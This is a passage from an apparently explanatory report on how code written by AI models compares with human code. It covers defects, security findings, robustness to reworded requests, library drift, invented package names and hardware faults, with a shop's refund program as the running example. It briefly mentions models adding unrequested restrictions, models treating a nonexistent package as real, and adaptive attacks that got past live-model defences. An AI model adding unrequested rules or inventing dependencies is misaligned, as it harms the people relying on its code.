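The models' functions contained fewer buffer overflows than people's, but they were also much shorter. The last row, calculated from the average function lengths, shows that no model had fewer buffer overflows per line than people. Severe findings per thousand lines come to about 1.8 for people, 1.5 for gpt-oss, 1.9 for Qwen and 5.8 for DeepSeek, so only gpt-oss still does better than people. Qwen's counts are also too low because 16% of its C functions were empty or invalid, and Semgrep can't find weaknesses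 in code it can't parse.

### A newer model on 600 hard tasks

By 2026, GPT-3.5 and the two coding models were well behind the best systems, so Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May of that year. They drew 200 tasks per language from CQBench, a benchmark they had built from tasks the older models handled poorly. For each task in CQBench, at least two of the three older models had written code with three or more findings and a shared type of defect or weakness.

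| Share of tasks with a finding | People | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Python, defects | 62.0% | 63.0% |
| Java, defects | 57.5% | 64.5% |
| C, defects | 72.0% | 68.5% |
| Python, security | 15.5% | 28.0% |
| Java, security | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| C, security | 40.0% | 46.5% |

Claude's code lacked several of the older models' peculiarities. Its functions were 99% as long as the human ones in Python, 95% in Java and 79% in C, so it matters much less whether defects are counted per function or per line. Its defects were spread over the categories much as people's were, and the totals were almost equal, with 933 for Claude and 947 for people.

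The security gap remained, at least in Python, where Claude's code had 26 command injections and human-written code had 8. Severe findings appeared in 7.5% of Claude's Python functions and 1.5% of the human-written ones. In C, Claude's code had 18 race conditions and human-written code had 9. The overall security difference was statistically significant in Python, borderline in C and not significant in Java.

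These percentages don't describe Claude's ordinary work. The benchmark's tasks were chosen based on the older models' findings, not people's, so any habit Claude shares with those models makes it look worse. Claude produced a finding of the type for which the task had been chosen on 63% of the tasks. Some tasks may themselves make such a finding likely, as when a function is supposed to run system commands.

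### Bug types said to be typical of models

Static findings leave out wrong decisions, the failure that a customer would notice. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2024) examined 333 faulty Python functions that three early models (CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and Codex) had written and that had failed their tests, and sorted the bugs into ten types. Two reviewers labelled each function separately and agreed on 78% of them before discussing the rest. Since 38% of the functions received more than one label, the percentages below are shares of all labels. The examples apply the types to the refund program.

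| Type | Share | What it could look like in the refund program |
|---|---|---|
| Misread task | 20.8% | It counts the 30 days from the order, not the delivery |
| Missing corner case | 15.3% | It crashes if an order has no delivery date |
| Silly mistake | 9.6% | Both branches of an `if` pay the refund |
| Invented object | 9.6% | It calls a function `get_return_limit` that does not exist |
| Incomplete code | 9.6% | It reads the order and stops |
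| Wrong attribute | 8.6% | It looks for `order.delivered`, but the field is `order.delivery_date` |
| Unrequested addition | 8.2% | It refuses refunds on sale items, which nobody asked for |
| Too close to the prompt | 6.5% | It handles only the example dates in the request |
| Syntax error | 6.1% | It lacks a closing bracket |
| Wrong input type | 5.9% | It tries to subtract a date from a piece of text |

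In *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code*, a review since extended to 126 studies, Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2025) conclude that most categories of bug in generated code also occur in code written by people. They also summarise a questionnaire that Tambon's group sent to practitioners and researchers, reporting that misunderstandings and forgotten edge cases resemble developers' own mistakes and are among the harder bugs to diagnose.

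The main exception Gao and colleagues name is hallucination, in which a model uses a function, object or software package that does not exist. Programmers also misremember names, but when they run the code they usually get an error message at once and correct the name before anyone else sees it. A model that writes a function in one go has no chance to do this.

Tambon and colleagues consider unrequested additions another sign that a model wrote the code. In their example, a function should have returned a program's command-line options, but Codex also sorted them alphabetically, which made the result wrong. They write that a human developer would rarely do this, but they had no sample of human bugs to check the claim against, and some developers may also add things nobody requested.

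The mix of bugs also varied with model quality. Missing corner cases made up 23.5% of the labels for Codex, the strongest of the three models, and 5.6% for CodeGen. Silly mistakes made up 7.8% for Codex and 14.7% for CodeGen. If this pattern continues in newer models, their bugs will look more like a competent programmer's oversights and will be harder for reviewers to spot. Three early models are weak evidence for a trend, though Claude's code resembled human code in its defect categories, which is consistent with one.

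In the review by Gao's group, 83% of the studies found functional bugs, meaning wrong results or missing features, and 48% found syntax errors. These figures count studies, not bugs, so we can't tell from the review which bugs are most common. Eighty-five per cent of the studies examined some version of GPT.

### Studies that reach other verdicts

In *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?*, Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues (2025) found fewer bugs in model-written code than in human-written code. They used SonarQube, a static analysis tool, to check GPT-4o's and human solutions to Python problems from programming websites. Human code accounted for 83% to 95% of the bugs found, depending on the problems' difficulty.

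Those percentages are shares of all the bugs in four sets of solutions, so a smaller set would have a smaller share even if its code were equally buggy. One set, from a version of GPT-4o with extra training on such problems, covered only 480 problems from a collection of 10,000. The researchers also ran 15 solutions from each set. All the human solutions passed their tests, compared with 53% of GPT-4o's solutions from a plain prompt and 47% of those from the specially trained version, which had produced the cleanest code according to SonarQube. GPT-4o's pass rate rose to 87% when the prompt included human solutions to the same problem, but this is a poor test of its own skill. Fifteen solutions per set is a small sample, but the results are a reason not to assume that code with fewer bugs in a static analysis works more often.

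*Human vs AI* (Lee, Ju and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and newer models use C functions that are dangerous if used carelessly, such as `strcpy`, which copies text without checking that it fits. The human code came from the accepted answers to 113 questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow, and three models answered each question three times. Static analysis flagged 54% of people's uses of such functions as unsafe, compared with 34% to 44% of the models'. But the models used these functions much more often and wrote longer programs, so here too the comparison depends on what the number of unsafe uses is divided by. The last two columns below are calculated from the published counts.

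| Author | Uses flagged as unsafe | Unsafe uses per file | Unsafe uses per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 0.27 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 34% | 0.93 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.00 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44% | 0.85 | 12 |

People had the highest percentage of uses that were unsafe, but the models' files contained more than three times as many unsafe uses, and the rate per line was nearly the same. The human percentage is based on only 57 uses, with a margin of error of about 13 points, so people may not actually be less careful than Gemini or Claude. The files also differ because the prompt asked the models for a complete program, while people on forums often post only the lines that answer the question.

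Code in real projects would be better evidence, but it is often unclear whether a person or a model wrote it. In *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) used software that guesses whether a model wrote a piece of code. They linked 10.8% of the human-labelled bugs from the vulnerability database NVD, and 5.6% of those from the automated testing service OSS-Fuzz, to code that a model had probably written. They call these shares small, but judging that requires knowing how much of the code models wrote. If models had written 5% of the code, 10.8% of the bugs would be about twice their proportional share, and if they had written 20%, it would be about half.

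The detector may also miss a lot of model-written code. The share of code it attributed to models fell in the eight projects that Ji and colleagues followed from 2021 to 2025, even though AI coding tools became common in those years and Google and Microsoft reported that models wrote 20% to 30% of their code. These projects may have been unusual, but newer models may also write code that the detector no longer identifies as model-written.

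CodeRabbit, which sells an AI tool for reviewing code, claims in *Our new report* (2025) that AI code creates 1.7 times as many problems as human code. The company examined 470 pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes to a project. It found an average of 10.83 issues per request in the 320 with signs of AI involvement and 6.45 in the 150 without. Logic and correctness issues were 75% more common in the AI group, and readability issues were more than three times as common. No category of issue appeared only in AI code, which agrees with the survey by Gao's group.

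CodeRabbit counted issues per request, not per line. If the AI requests were 1.7 times as long, the two groups had the same density of issues. The company also acknowledges that some requests counted as human may contain unlabelled AI code, which would tend to make the measured difference smaller than the true one. *Study finds AI-generated code far buggier than human work* (Knowles, 2025) reports that the statistical analysis used Poisson rate ratios. A basic Poisson model assumes that issues occur independently. Since CodeRabbit reports that a few AI requests had very many issues each, such a model would overstate the certainty of the result.

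Improta and colleagues mention two further studies of public projects. One, *Debt behind the AI boom*, found that a substantial fraction of the problems in AI-written changes never get fixed. The other study's researchers, like Ji's group, had to infer which code came from a model.

### What the programmer knew and the model did not

The paired functions leave little doubt about who wrote each one. The models' versions are known to be theirs, and the human Python and Java functions come from a 2019 collection, before AI coding assistants were common. However, the humans and the models worked under different conditions. The human code comes from published projects, whose programmers could read the surrounding files, run the code, and correct it after a colleague or user complained. The models had a docstring of roughly 25 to 40 words, one attempt, and a limit of 512 tokens.

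A docstring can also leave out what the programmer knew. One function in the study by Tambon and colleagues had to check "if the host is the localhost", meaning whether a network name refers to the user's own computer. Codex accepted three standard names for it, `localhost`, `127.0.0.1` and `::1`. The project's version also accepted the computer's individual network name, which the docstring does not mention, so the reviewers labelled Codex's answer a missing corner case. However, the project's version does not list `::1`. Tambon's group had already excluded functions that depend on other parts of their project, because a programmer who didn't know the project would also struggle to write them from the docstring.

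The models may have been trained on the original functions, which would have given them an advantage. Improta and colleagues point out that memorized code would make the models' versions more like the human ones, so memorization can't explain the differences they found.

Current coding agents work under conditions closer to a programmer's because they can search a project, run its tests and revise their first attempt. This should remove many invented names and syntax errors before anyone reviews the code, but it won't necessarily help when the agent misreads the task. If the shop's agent counts the 30 days from the order, its tests may do the same, and its program will pass them.

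## Measuring how small changes carry through generated code

A small change in the wording of the shop's request may change whether an agent counts the 30 days from the order or from the delivery. The finished program can also give opposite decisions on two nearly identical orders. Testers measure these effects separately because the first depends on the model that writes the program and the second on the program itself.

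### Different text, behaviour and correctness

Two wordings of the request may produce programs that differ in text, behaviour or correctness. Their text can differ while their behaviour is the same. For example, `days <= 30` and `days < 31` accept the same returns if days are whole numbers. Their behaviour can also differ without either being wrong, as when they list the day's refunds in different orders and the shop doesn't care which. They differ in correctness only if one meets the specification and the other does not.

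Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, give an example where these measures disagree. They asked Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model, for a program that orders tasks arriving at different times by always taking the shortest one waiting. For the original request, the model wrote a short program that sorts all the tasks by length. When the researchers randomly capitalized some letters in the request, it wrote a longer program that simulates a clock. The two programs behave differently, but as printed, both are wrong. The first ignores arrival times, so it may pick a task that hasn't arrived. The second never removes a finished task from its list, so it never stops. Comparing the texts would suggest that the capitals had a large effect, even though test results would show none because both programs fail.

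### How far a request can move

Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, measure how much a request can change before the program's behaviour does. Let $t$ be the original request, $D$ the set of rewordings under study, and $\lVert x,t\rVert$ the distance between a rewording $x$ and the original. A rewording fails if the resulting program behaves differently from the program for $t$. The minimal distance to failure is the distance to the nearest failing rewording:

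$$\Delta(t)=\min_{x\in D}\{\lVert x,t\rVert : x \text{ fails}\}.$$

A rewording is safe if it doesn't fail and no closer one fails either. The maximal safe distance is the distance to the farthest safe rewording:

$$\nabla(t)=\max_{x\in D}\{\lVert x,t\rVert : x \text{ is safe}\}.$$

Suppose the refund request has four rewordings, at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.35 and 0.5, and only the third fails. The minimal distance to failure is 0.35 and the maximal safe distance is 0.2. The fourth rewording works, but 0.5 isn't a safe distance because a closer rewording fails. For inputs that can vary continuously, such as pixel values, the two distances are equal, since there is always another input in between. With text there may be no wording between 0.2 and 0.35, so a tester needs both numbers.

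The published procedure estimates both distances for each task:

1. Replace up to five words of the request with near neighbours from GloVe, a model that places words close together if they occur in similar contexts. This gave 236 rewordings per task on average.
2. Sort the rewordings by their distance from the original.
3. Have the model write a program for the original request and then for each rewording, nearest first.
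4. Generate test inputs from both programs and run both on all of them.
5. Stop at the first difference, and record the distances of that rewording and of the last one that passed. If nothing fails, generate more rewordings and continue.

A model's two scores are its average safe distance and average failure distance across tasks. Paul and colleagues ran the procedure with Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama 2, Codex and Falcon on 900 Java tasks, and needed only about 14 or 15 programs per task. The programs' behaviour typically changed once two or three words had been replaced. Measured as straight-line distance between sentence vectors, the safe and failure scores were 0.50 and 0.53 for Gemini Pro 1.0, and 0.37 and 0.40 for Llama 2. Robustness fell as tasks became more complex, and was lower for multi-threading than for arrays. All four models are old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

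The ranking also depends partly on the distance measure. A measure based on similarity of meaning showed a significant advantage for Gemini Pro over each of the other models, but most of the other nine measures didn't.

Some of the recorded failures may be reasonable responses to a changed request. GloVe matches words by how they are used, not strictly by what they mean, so a substitution can change the request. For example, one reworded request was for a program to "replace a specified protagonist while another character". The procedure also compares each program with the one generated for the original request, so a rewording that turns a wrong program into a right one can count as a failure.

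Random variation can also make a model look more fragile, because the procedure stops at the first difference. If a model wrote a differently behaving program in 10% of repeated runs of the same request, 14 harmless rewordings would have a 77% chance ($1-0.9^{14}$) of producing at least one apparent failure. A tester should therefore measure the variation between repeated runs before testing rewordings.

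### From ReCode to richer requests

*ReCode* (2022) was an early benchmark for this kind of test. It applied more than 30 changes to the task descriptions, function names, code syntax and code format of short Python problems from HumanEval and MBPP. People judged that over 90% of the altered tasks kept their meaning. One of its worst-case measures counts a task as solved only if the model solves all five randomly altered versions. This resembles pass^k, but varies the prompt instead of repeating it. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which presents the evaluation again, reports that CodeGen did better on this measure than InCoder and GPT-J when each had about 6 billion parameters. All three models are now mainly of historical interest.

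The choice of short problems mattered. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, compared HumanEval, whose descriptions average 231 characters, with 1,055 competition problems from LiveCodeBench, which include a full description, input limits, format rules and worked examples. They removed one requirement from each problem, made its wording vaguer, or added typing and formatting errors. Ten models then wrote one program for each version at temperature zero.

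| Change to the request | Average change in score, HumanEval | Average change in score, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One requirement removed | −11.8 points | −0.9 points |
| Vaguer wording and names | −7.1 points | −0.2 points |
| Typing and formatting errors | −1.5 points | −0.4 points |

Akli and colleagues attribute the difference to repetition, since a worked example can supply information missing from the description. Only part of the large drop in the first row is due to defects in the models. If a request no longer says where to insert a number in a list, a program that puts it somewhere else may satisfy the new request but fail the old tests.

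Part of the drop in the second row came from function names. Claude Sonnet 4's HumanEval score rose by 0.6 points when the researchers reworded only the description, but fell by 7.3 points when they also renamed the functions and their inputs. The original names may have helped the model recall known solutions, since the benchmark's problems have leaked into training data.

The average score changes on LiveCodeBench are small partly because many changes on individual problems cancel out. With vaguer wording, Claude Sonnet 4 failed 64 problems it had solved before and solved 52 it had failed. Its result changed on 11% of the problems, but its score fell by only 1.2 points.

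One of the improvements came on a problem that asked for the shortest trip visiting every city in a road network. The original problem gave an upper limit of $10^9$ for road lengths, and a note beside an example warned about overflow (a number too large for its storage space). The model's program doubled the total road length and subtracted the longest single road, when it should have subtracted the longest route. On the example, it got $2\times 9-4=14$ instead of $2\times 9-7=11$. After the researchers deleted the limit, the model wrote a correct program. They think the limit had led it to use a memorised shortcut.

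That explanation may fit this problem, but the totals give it limited support. At least two models improved on each of 69 problems when the wording was made vaguer, and on each of 27 when a requirement was removed. If each model's improvements had fallen on problems at random, the counts would have been about 58 and 31. The best evidence that some prompts mislead models is the 15 problems on which three or more models improved under vaguer wording, compared with about six expected by chance.

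Deliberate rewording can help more. *From Failing to Passing* (Akli, Akli and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic search to find rules for rewriting problems, such as replacing mathematical symbols with plain English. With rules developed for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 26 of the 72 LiveCodeBench problems it had failed. It solved 20 when shown its own code and the error message instead. But the researchers rewrote only problems the model had failed, so these figures leave out any problems it had solved but would have failed after rewriting.

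### Reasoning before writing the code

Asking a model to plan first might protect it from a badly worded request. Liu and colleagues, whose scheduling example appears above, compared prompts that asked only for code with prompts that first asked for pseudocode, an informal outline of the program. They made seven kinds of change to the descriptions of 210 hard Python problems and 298 more realistic tasks. For each change, they calculated $(P_o-P_p)/P_o$, where $P_o$ and $P_p$ are the success rates before and after it, and averaged the absolute values.

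| Change to the description | Code only | Pseudocode first |
|---|---|---|
| Random capitals | 9.7% | 12.7% |
| Swapped letters | 15.8% | 16.7% |
| Replaced letters | 14.5% | 19.7% |
| Changed word endings | 10.1% | 22.1% |
| Added synonyms | 12.5% | 8.0% |
| Translation into another language and back | 10.3% | 6.4% |

With pseudocode, the results changed less when the description was rephrased but more when its words were damaged. The figures are absolute values, which count an improvement the same as a loss, so they don't show how much harm the changes did. A 10% change can also be only five or six problems, since Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved about 55 of the 210 hard problems when asked for code alone. At the sampling temperatures used, 0.5 and 1.0, two runs of the same prompt could easily differ by that many. On unaltered problems, asking for pseudocode lowered GPT-5-mini's success rate from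 55.2% to 49.0%, so it isn't a general remedy.

### When the request is itself a program

A request can also consist of code, as when a model translates a program from one language to another. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that translates C into Rust, a language designed to prevent many memory errors. The system compiles each translation, runs it and the original on many generated inputs, and reports any errors or differences to the model, which tries again.

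Without feedback, GPT-4o mini produced at least one acceptable translation in five runs for 69% of 50 C files. One round of feedback raised this to 78%, and further rounds raised it only to 79%. Feedback also reduced the differences between models.

Weiss and colleagues then altered the C code in 51 ways that preserved its behaviour, for instance by renaming variables or swapping one kind of loop for another. Most changes had little effect. The main exception was having a language model move blocks of code into separate functions, which made translation harder. Success was much lower when the researchers took each file's worst result across 20 randomly chosen versions than when they took its best. The best results exceeded those for the unaltered code by up to 9%.

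The system can use the best result because it can check every translation against the original. A shop that can't check its refund program can't tell which version is good, so the worst result is the safer guide. The C code also specifies exactly what the translation must do, whereas an English request may allow several different programs, so the small effects here don't imply that rewording a request is equally harmless. Even for code, failing to find a difference doesn't prove that two programs are equivalent. Most files longer than 1,000 tokens also failed.

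### Small changes to the program's own input

Once the program exists, the wording of the request no longer affects its output. Its inputs include numbers, such as prices, which have a natural distance. A program $P$ is continuous at an input $x_0$ if, for every tolerance $\varepsilon>0$, there is a distance $\delta>0$ such that

$$|x-x_0|<\delta\ \Rightarrow\ |P(x)-P(x_0)|<\varepsilon.$$

A program is continuous if the change in its output can be kept as small as one likes by keeping the change in its input small enough. A Lipschitz bound is stricter because it limits the change in output to a fixed multiple of the change in input. Chaudhuri, Gulwani and colleagues (2011) point out in *Proving Programs Robust* that $e^x$ is continuous but has no Lipschitz bound.

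Engineers rely on continuity when they test physical objects. Hamlet, in *Continuity in Software Systems*, gives the example of a lever tested under a few loads and trusted under the loads in between. The same reasoning works for a program with a Lipschitz bound, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. If a refund never changes by more than the price does, and the program is tested at prices of 40, 42, 44 and so on, then every price in between is within 1 of a tested price, and its refund is within 1 of a tested refund. If every tested refund is more than 1 inside the permitted range, the refunds in between are also within that range.

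Conditional statements can break this reasoning. Suppose the shop automatically refunds items costing up to 100 and sends requests for more expensive ones to an employee. The program pays 100.00 for an item that cost 100.00 but nothing for one that cost 100.01. A one-cent difference changes the outcome, as it should, because the shop set the limit at 100.

A condition doesn't always cause a jump. *Continuity and Robustness of Programs* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman, 2012) describes a largely automatic way to prove that a program is continuous. For a statement of the form "if $b$, do $P_1$, otherwise do $P_2$", the method proves that each branch is continuous and that the two agree wherever a tiny change could flip $b$. If the shop instead paid the full price up to 100 and half of anything above that, both branches would give 100 at the limit, so there would be no jump. The method never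 certifies a discontinuous program, but it may fail to certify a continuous one.

The answer can also depend on which output the tester examines. In a network of $N$ roads, changing every length by at most $\varepsilon$ changes the length of the shortest route by at most $N\varepsilon$, but the route itself may change completely. Storing prices as whole cents makes the definition trivial, because a price then cannot change by less than one cent. A tester can still check whether a one-cent change in price changes the refund by more than a fixed number of cents.

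### When a jump is a defect

Whether a jump is a defect depends on the specification. For the shop that refunds up to 100 automatically, a program without the jump would be wrong, because it would pay for the item that cost 100.01. A robustness score that rewarded small output changes would rate this faulty program above the correct one. If the model wrote `price < 100` instead of `price <= 100`, the jump would be about the right size but would fall between 99.99 and 100.00, so the program would deny a refund that the shop owes on an item that cost exactly 100.

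The shop refunds the first 100 of an item's price in full and half of the rest, so any large jump in the refund at 100 is a defect. If the model's program mistakenly halves the whole price of items over 100, it refunds 100.00 for an item that cost 100.00 but 50.01 for one that cost 100.02. A tester can see the mistake without working out the correct refund. Hamlet sees this as an advantage of testing on both sides of a condition, since a tester who knows that the output should be continuous needs no other oracle. Away from such boundaries, the output of ordinary programs often varies smoothly. A commentary in *Communications of the ACM* suggests that testing works in practice because programmers naturally aim for continuity.

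Boundary tests also help compare programs generated from two wordings of a request. If one program uses `<` and the other `<=`, their results differ only at exactly 100.00. That is one of the 20,000 possible prices from 0.01 to 200.00, so 1,000 random prices would miss the difference 95% of the time. A test at 100.00 reveals it, and the shop's rule determines which program is right. If the request says only that "small" refunds are automatic, the shop must choose the limit before anyone can say where the output should change.

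## How a generated program responds to shift, attack and faults

Tests of rewording and boundary values check the refund program under stable conditions. In use, data formats and libraries change, customers look for loopholes, and chips fail. A fixed program responds to each of these differently from a live model, which decides every case itself.

### Changed formats and changed rules

A program's assumptions are fixed in its code. Suppose the refund program expects delivery dates such as 2026-05-04, and the warehouse's new software sends "4 May 2026". The program stops with an error, and somebody notices. A live model would probably read either form. Most of the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested handled changed data formats well, but they did not test generated programs, so the model's advantage here is an inference.

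Other changes give no warning. If the new software counts the days since dispatch but keeps the old field name, the program still runs but refuses some customers who are within the limit. A live model that receives only the number would make the same mistake.

A rule change also affects both the program and the model until somebody edits the code or the instructions. They differ more in unforeseen cases, such as when the courier loses a parcel on its way back. The program may refuse the refund because there is no return date. The model might find a sensible answer or make up a policy. Nobody has tested which would make fewer bad decisions.

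### Changed and outdated libraries

Most programs rely on libraries, which are code that other people maintain and update. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, studied 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js (which runs JavaScript programs outside a browser) and the database software SQLite, and built 66 small tasks that these changes affect. In 34 tasks the change was explicit, in 25 it silently altered a result, and in 7 no safe repair existed. One silent change made Python's `sum` function more accurate, so new totals no longer matched the ones stored in a ledger.

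The researchers ran the unrepaired programs on the new versions in 52 of these tasks. Checks on typical inputs caught the problem in 34. In the other 18, the program passed every check but gave wrong results on other inputs. The researchers also used the release notes to write one extra input per task. These inputs exposed the problem in all 52 tasks, which the researchers had made a requirement when designing them. A model that had seen the release notes but not the program wrote up to three inputs per task, which exposed the problem in 50. The researchers wrote the old programs themselves and chose changes they knew would break them, so the figures don't show how often an ordinary update would break a generated program.

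The shop could ask a model to repair the program after an update. In another experiment, three models wrote whole new programs. The figures below cover only wrong programs that ran without error on the typical input.

| Model | Wrong programs accepted, typical inputs only | With one input from the release notes |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.7% | 11.4% |
| qwen3.6 | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 71.3% | 48.1% |

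GPT-5.6-luna, the strongest of the three, wrote few wrong programs, but they were the hardest to catch.

A generated program can also be out of date from the start. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports library-related errors in 84 of 100 generated Python files for tasks that need external libraries, with an average of 2.7 errors per faulty file.

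Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, asked ten models to write Python programs for more than 700 tasks and to name a version for every library. They then ran the same code under four versions of Python. These are the shares of programs that passed their tests:

| Model | Python 3.8 | Python 3.10 | Python 3.12 | Python 3.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.9% | 46.9% | 49.7% | 12.6% |
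| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.4% | 30.1% | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28.0% | 38.3% | 16.7% | 5.7% |

The models tended to name old library versions. The median version was released 9 to 31 months before the end of a model's training data, depending on the model. Many old versions can't be installed without a module that Python removed in version 3.12.

Most of these failures were easy to notice. Under Python 3.12, between 424 and 611 of the 724 programs from each of nine models stopped before any test could begin, typically because a library would not install. GPT-5.4's programs usually ran, and their failures were less obvious. Of its 372 failures, 57% produced wrong results and 35% produced error messages during the run. Some of the wrong results probably came from ordinary programming mistakes unrelated to versions.

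Wang and colleagues tested whether the code or the library version caused installation failures by keeping the code unchanged and replacing the failing version with one at most three releases away. This resolved between 17% and 55% of the failures they selected, depending on the model. Listing suitable versions in the prompt helped more, raising Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass rate from 7.3% to 45.9%, although GPT-5.4, which had already chosen workable versions, did not improve.

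The shop can avoid surprises by freezing the versions its program uses, but it then misses security fixes, and catching up later may be hard. For 95% of the vulnerable versions the models named, every release in the same major series had at least one known vulnerability. Moving to a version with no known vulnerabilities would therefore require a larger upgrade, which is more likely to break the program.

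A live model does not import these libraries when it decides a case, but it depends on serving software that also changes, as Anthropic's three bugs in 2025 showed. These studies measured how library changes affect programs, but any comparison with a live model is an inference.

### A fixed target and shared flaws

The wording of a request cannot affect a program that reads only the order record. Live models are much more vulnerable, since adaptive attacks got past most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. But an attacker can study a fixed program at leisure, and a trick that works once will work again, whereas against a live model it might fail on the next attempt. For example, if the program takes the return date from a form that the customer fills in, a customer on day 50 can enter an earlier date, and so can everyone who hears about the trick.

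The program is easier to repair than the model. The shop can fix the flaw for every customer at once by taking the date from the courier's records instead, whereas a model has no single line to correct. This comparison is based on how the two systems work and on separate studies of attacks, in which nobody attacked a model and its program side by side.

Separately generated programs may also share a flaw. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared such programs written for the same tasks. They differed moderately in structure but often failed on the same inputs, and failures that looked different often had the same underlying fault. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability only from 88% to 91%. If five programs were each right 88% of the time and failed independently, the vote would be right 98.6% of the time.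 The study concerned accidental failures, but an attacker who finds an input that defeats one shop's program has good reason to try it on another's.

Models also choose the same library versions. When the models in the study by Wang and colleagues named a version of `requests`, a popular library for fetching web pages, they named 2.31.0, which has a known vulnerability, 75% of the time. Programs that follow this choice share the vulnerability, though whether an attacker can exploit it depends on how each program uses the library.

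Shared weaknesses are not a clear reason to prefer either a generated program or a live model. Shops that use the same live model also share its weaknesses, and attacks developed against one model often work on others.

### Packages that do not exist

Generated code carries a risk that a model deciding refunds does not, because someone has to install the packages the code names. Python and JavaScript programmers usually get them from the public registries PyPI and npm, where anyone can publish. If a model invents a package name, an attacker can publish harmful code under that name. A programmer who follows the model's suggestion then installs the harmful code, which can spread to software that depends on the program.

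Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models invent package names. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and collected 2.23 million package recommendations, of which 19.7% named packages that did not exist. The average rate of invented names was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. In total, the models invented 205,474 different names.

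Many of the invented names recurred. The researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. This repetition helps an attacker predict which names the next programmer will see. However, 81% of the names each came from only one of the 16 models.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the experiment with the same prompts on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. Invented names made up 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions, about the level of the commercial models in the first study, and the open model was no longer an outlier. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because Spracklen and colleagues also asked each model to list the packages its code needed, while Churilov counted only names in install commands and import statements. All five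 models had 104 invented names in common, so a harmful package published under one of them could reach users of several companies' models.

Package hallucination rates remain higher for weaker models. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a rate of 24.7% for Python, averaged over eight models, some of them very small. Giving the models retrieved information reduced the rate to 11.5%. A user can also introduce the false name. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), 16 of 17 models treated a nonexistent package as real when asked for help with it. One of the 16 replied with installation instructions, a list of options and a security tip.

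It is less clear how often attackers exploit invented package names. Of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's study, 25 had owners about six months later, and at least one of those packages had carried malware. Some of the owners may have been researchers or defenders. The models also suggested at least 23 names whose packages had contained malware that the registries later removed. An earlier trial suggests that people do install packages with invented names. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under an invented name and counted 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated systems also download packages, so probably fewer than 30,000 people did.

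Checking that a package exists does not show that it is safe, because an attacker may already have registered the invented name. Spracklen and colleagues also tried further training, which cut one small model's rate of invented packages from 16.1% to 2.7% but reduced the share of short programming problems it solved from 51.4% to 25.3%. A list of approved packages is safer, though someone has to maintain it.

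### Flipped bits in a program and in a network

Suppose the refund program stores its 30-day limit as the binary number 00011110. Flipping one of the eight bits changes the limit to 31, 28, 26, 22, 14, 62, 94 or 158. A customer who returns a parcel on day 12 still gets a refund in every case. Engineers call this masking, because the error doesn't affect the output. On day 30, four of the eight flips cause a wrongful refusal. On day 40, three cause a wrongful payment. These wrong results are silent corruptions, because the program keeps running normally. If the flip hits a memory address instead, the program may crash, because the operating system stops it when it tries to use memory that doesn't belong to it.

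Most single bit flips in a network have little effect because each changes only one of thousands of terms. If a flip changes the program's limit, nothing else in the program compensates for the error, so a flip that hits the program may be more likely to change a decision. However, a random flip is far more likely to hit the model, because a billion parameters in bfloat16 occupy 16 billion bits, 200,000 times as many as the 80,000 bits of a 10-kilobyte program. Flips can also occur in the operating system and other software that both need.

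Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, offer indirect evidence of how much damage an ordinary program can tolerate. They took 22 programs, from simple sorting routines to web servers, and copied, deleted or swapped random pieces of the code that the tests ran. On average, 36.8% of the altered versions still passed all their tests, and the share was at least 21.2% for every program.

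Weak tests explain part of this. The average was 43.7% for large programs, whose tests reached much less of the code, and 26.7% for four sorting programs whose tests ran every line. But the researchers inspected 35 altered versions that had passed one sorting program's tests, and all of them sorted correctly. Twelve printed different spacing, ten changed internal values that did not matter, and six did unnecessary work.

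The same sorting program gives a rough estimate of how often edits cause silent failures. 84.8% of the edits passed when the test required only that the altered program compile and run without crashing, but only about 27% passed when the test also checked the output. More than half of the edits therefore produced a program that ran to the end and gave a wrong answer.

These results don't show how the shop's refund program would behave on a faulty chip. The edits changed whole statements or instructions, while a flipped bit may change a number only briefly. Schulte and colleagues state that they did not study errors during execution. People also wrote all the programs, and a generated program with fewer redundant checks might mask fewer errors. Ordinary programs can certainly fail silently on bad hardware. At Facebook, for example, a faulty core made files disappear. We can only infer whether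 the refund program would make more or fewer wrong decisions than the model on the same machine.

### Failing services and missing checks

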